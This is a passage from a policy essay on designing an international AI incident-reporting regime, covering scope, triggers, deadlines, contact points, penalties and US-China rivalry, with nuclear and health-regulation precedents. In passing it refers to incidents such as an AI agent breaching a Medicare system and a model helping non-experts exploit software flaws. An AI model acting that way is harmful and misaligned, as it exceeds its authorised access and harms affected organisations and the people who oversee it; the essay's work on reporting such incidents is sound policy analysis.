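An AI agreement's *scope* should include deliberate acts as well as accidents, to avoid repeating the argument over whether sabotage is an "accident". Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely determine it early, and because the health regulations cover both natural and deliberate outbreaks. The scope should also include tests inside companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting duty only for models that a company has released to the public, although it notes that developers could prepare for internal use in the same way. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases of 2026 both began in internal tests, which suggests that the wider scope is necessary.

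For the *trigger*, the health regulations and Gomez and colleagues both support a short list of events that always require notification, with a few questions to decide whether other events must be reported. Ortega's alternative is for a developer to write a "national security case", a structured argument that a model is not dangerous, before releasing it, and then to be required to report any event that weakens the argument. If a company had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert exploit software flaws, evidence that the model had given such help would be an incident even if nobody was harmed. This approach covers near misses well, but it gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible.

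The European Community's nuclear alert system suggests another trigger for reporting, though applying it to AI is an inference. A member state must send a warning when it decides to protect its own people. A developer could similarly be required to report when it stops a training run for safety reasons, cuts off an agent's access or opens a file on a security incident. In the Medicare case, the duty would have arisen by 12 August, when OpenAI's security team documented the breach. However, staff might avoid documenting incidents so that they don't have to report them.

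Ortega proposes a deadline of 24 hours after discovery. Under it, the Medicare warning would have come by about 13 August, roughly eight weeks after the event instead of twelve. The rule for American reactor operators suggests a way to shorten the remaining delay. Their 15 minutes start when the readings become available, whether or not anyone has understood them. A developer could not check every record that fast, but a law could give it 72 hours to review the logs of any agent with internet access, then 24 hours to report what it found or should have found. These figures are illustrative and come from no published proposal. Under them, the warning would have been due by 23 June.

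The *addressee* matters because OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models before release. For the Chinese end, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institutional structure that combines technical testing, diplomacy and authority over national security. The nuclear system works without such a structure because the IAEA's manual separates the office that always answers from the authority that decides. This suggests that a state could open an AI contact point before settling which ministry is in charge. The developer should also warn the victim directly, since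 every office a nuclear warning passes through adds delay.

On *content*, the Convention's division between a quick first notice and later details is worth copying. IAPS, an American think tank where Karson and Koh work, recommends a standard text template for the channel with China. Experts are also drafting an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, for the minimum information in an AI incident report. According to a presentation by NIST, the US standards agency, the draft does not cover the criteria for deciding when to report. The nuclear drafters also found it easier to agree on a list of details than on a threshold. Unlike a nuclear notice, an AI notice could help others copy the method of entry, which suggests that this detail should go only to the owner of the affected system until the owner has fixed the flaw.

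Specialists differ over whether AI needs an international hub like the IAEA. Karson and Koh prefer an arrangement between the United States and China, because those countries lead in the most advanced AI and a small group is easier to organise. That is sensible for preventing a crisis between the two, but it would not have helped Australia. The nuclear record suggests that a hub is most useful when it can ask questions. The IAEA made the first call to Tokyo in 2011, and in 2017 it collected readings from across Europe. An AI hub should therefore be able to receive reports from victims and outside researchers, and to require an answer from the developer's government, as the WHO can. This recommendation is also an inference, and no existing body is ready to take on the role.

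The last choice is the *penalty*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as separate questions. Both matter here, because an engineer who can report anonymously gives a regulator another way to learn what a company is hiding. The nuclear Convention has no penalties, and this did not make governments candid, though fear of paying for the damage probably does encourage silence. It therefore seems sensible to fine companies for reporting late or hiding an incident, and to be more lenient about the incident itself if they report it promptly.

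Compensation can be handled separately. Tran examines pooled funds and insurance, which can pay victims without first establishing which company in a long chain was at fault. Tran also warns that national liability systems work badly across borders, because courts must decide whose law applies and standards of compensation differ. States could at least require each other to explain past failures. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes consultation and review after each incident, which the nuclear Convention never required.

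### Objections

Critics may say that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Over roughly eleven months of events, OpenAI's notices alone averaged about one organisation every three days. Other developers would add more, and the number will probably grow as companies use more agents. Unnecessary alarms also do harm, as the publicity after the Krško leak showed.

The best way to limit false alarms is to use two kinds of message. Gomez and colleagues distinguish an alert from an escalation, much as the European nuclear system separates information messages from emergency alerts. Minor AI incidents could go into a shared database that analysts search for patterns, while a few listed events would prompt an immediate call to someone at any hour. Some false alarms would remain, because a cautious company would still choose the higher category too often. But a false alarm usually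 takes up some hours of work, whereas the Medicare flaw stayed open for 88 days.

Military secrecy is a harder problem, because governments will not report that a secret AI system has malfunctioned, and those systems may be the most dangerous. An AI agreement would probably leave such systems to voluntary promises, as the 1986 convention did with nuclear weapons. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel they propose, partly because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts.

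But the 1971 agreement shows that rivals will accept a duty to report weapons accidents when silence might get them attacked. A separate military agreement could likewise require notice only when the other side might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. The message would need to state only that the action was unintended and what the sender was doing to stop it, without describing the system that failed. In VOA's report on the channel, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. The agreement would leave out most military accidents, including many that harm civilians, but it would cover those most likely to start a war.

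Rivalry could defeat even a modest agreement. The day after the September summit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that earlier that month three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. Each side has reason to suspect the other would use incident reports to learn about its technology or embarrass it.

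A narrow agreement on reporting incidents can avoid much of the conflict over revealing technology, because a report that an agent entered a particular website at a particular time reveals little about how to build a better agent. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks. They favour an informal exchange of technical practices over anything like an arms control treaty. The Cold War agreements show that rivals can exchange warnings without trusting each other, as long as each fears a misunderstanding more than it fears revealing information.

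The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 are the best evidence against this reply, because the lines existed and China chose not to pick up. Karson and Koh propose using the channel for routine exchanges so that answering becomes a habit. The IAEA's surprise tests of contact points serve a similar purpose. A monthly test message between Washington and Beijing would take little effort, but it would prove only that somebody answers in quiet times. In a crisis, either government could still ignore the call to show its anger, so a developer's duty to warn foreign victims directly should not depend on whether the two governments are speaking.
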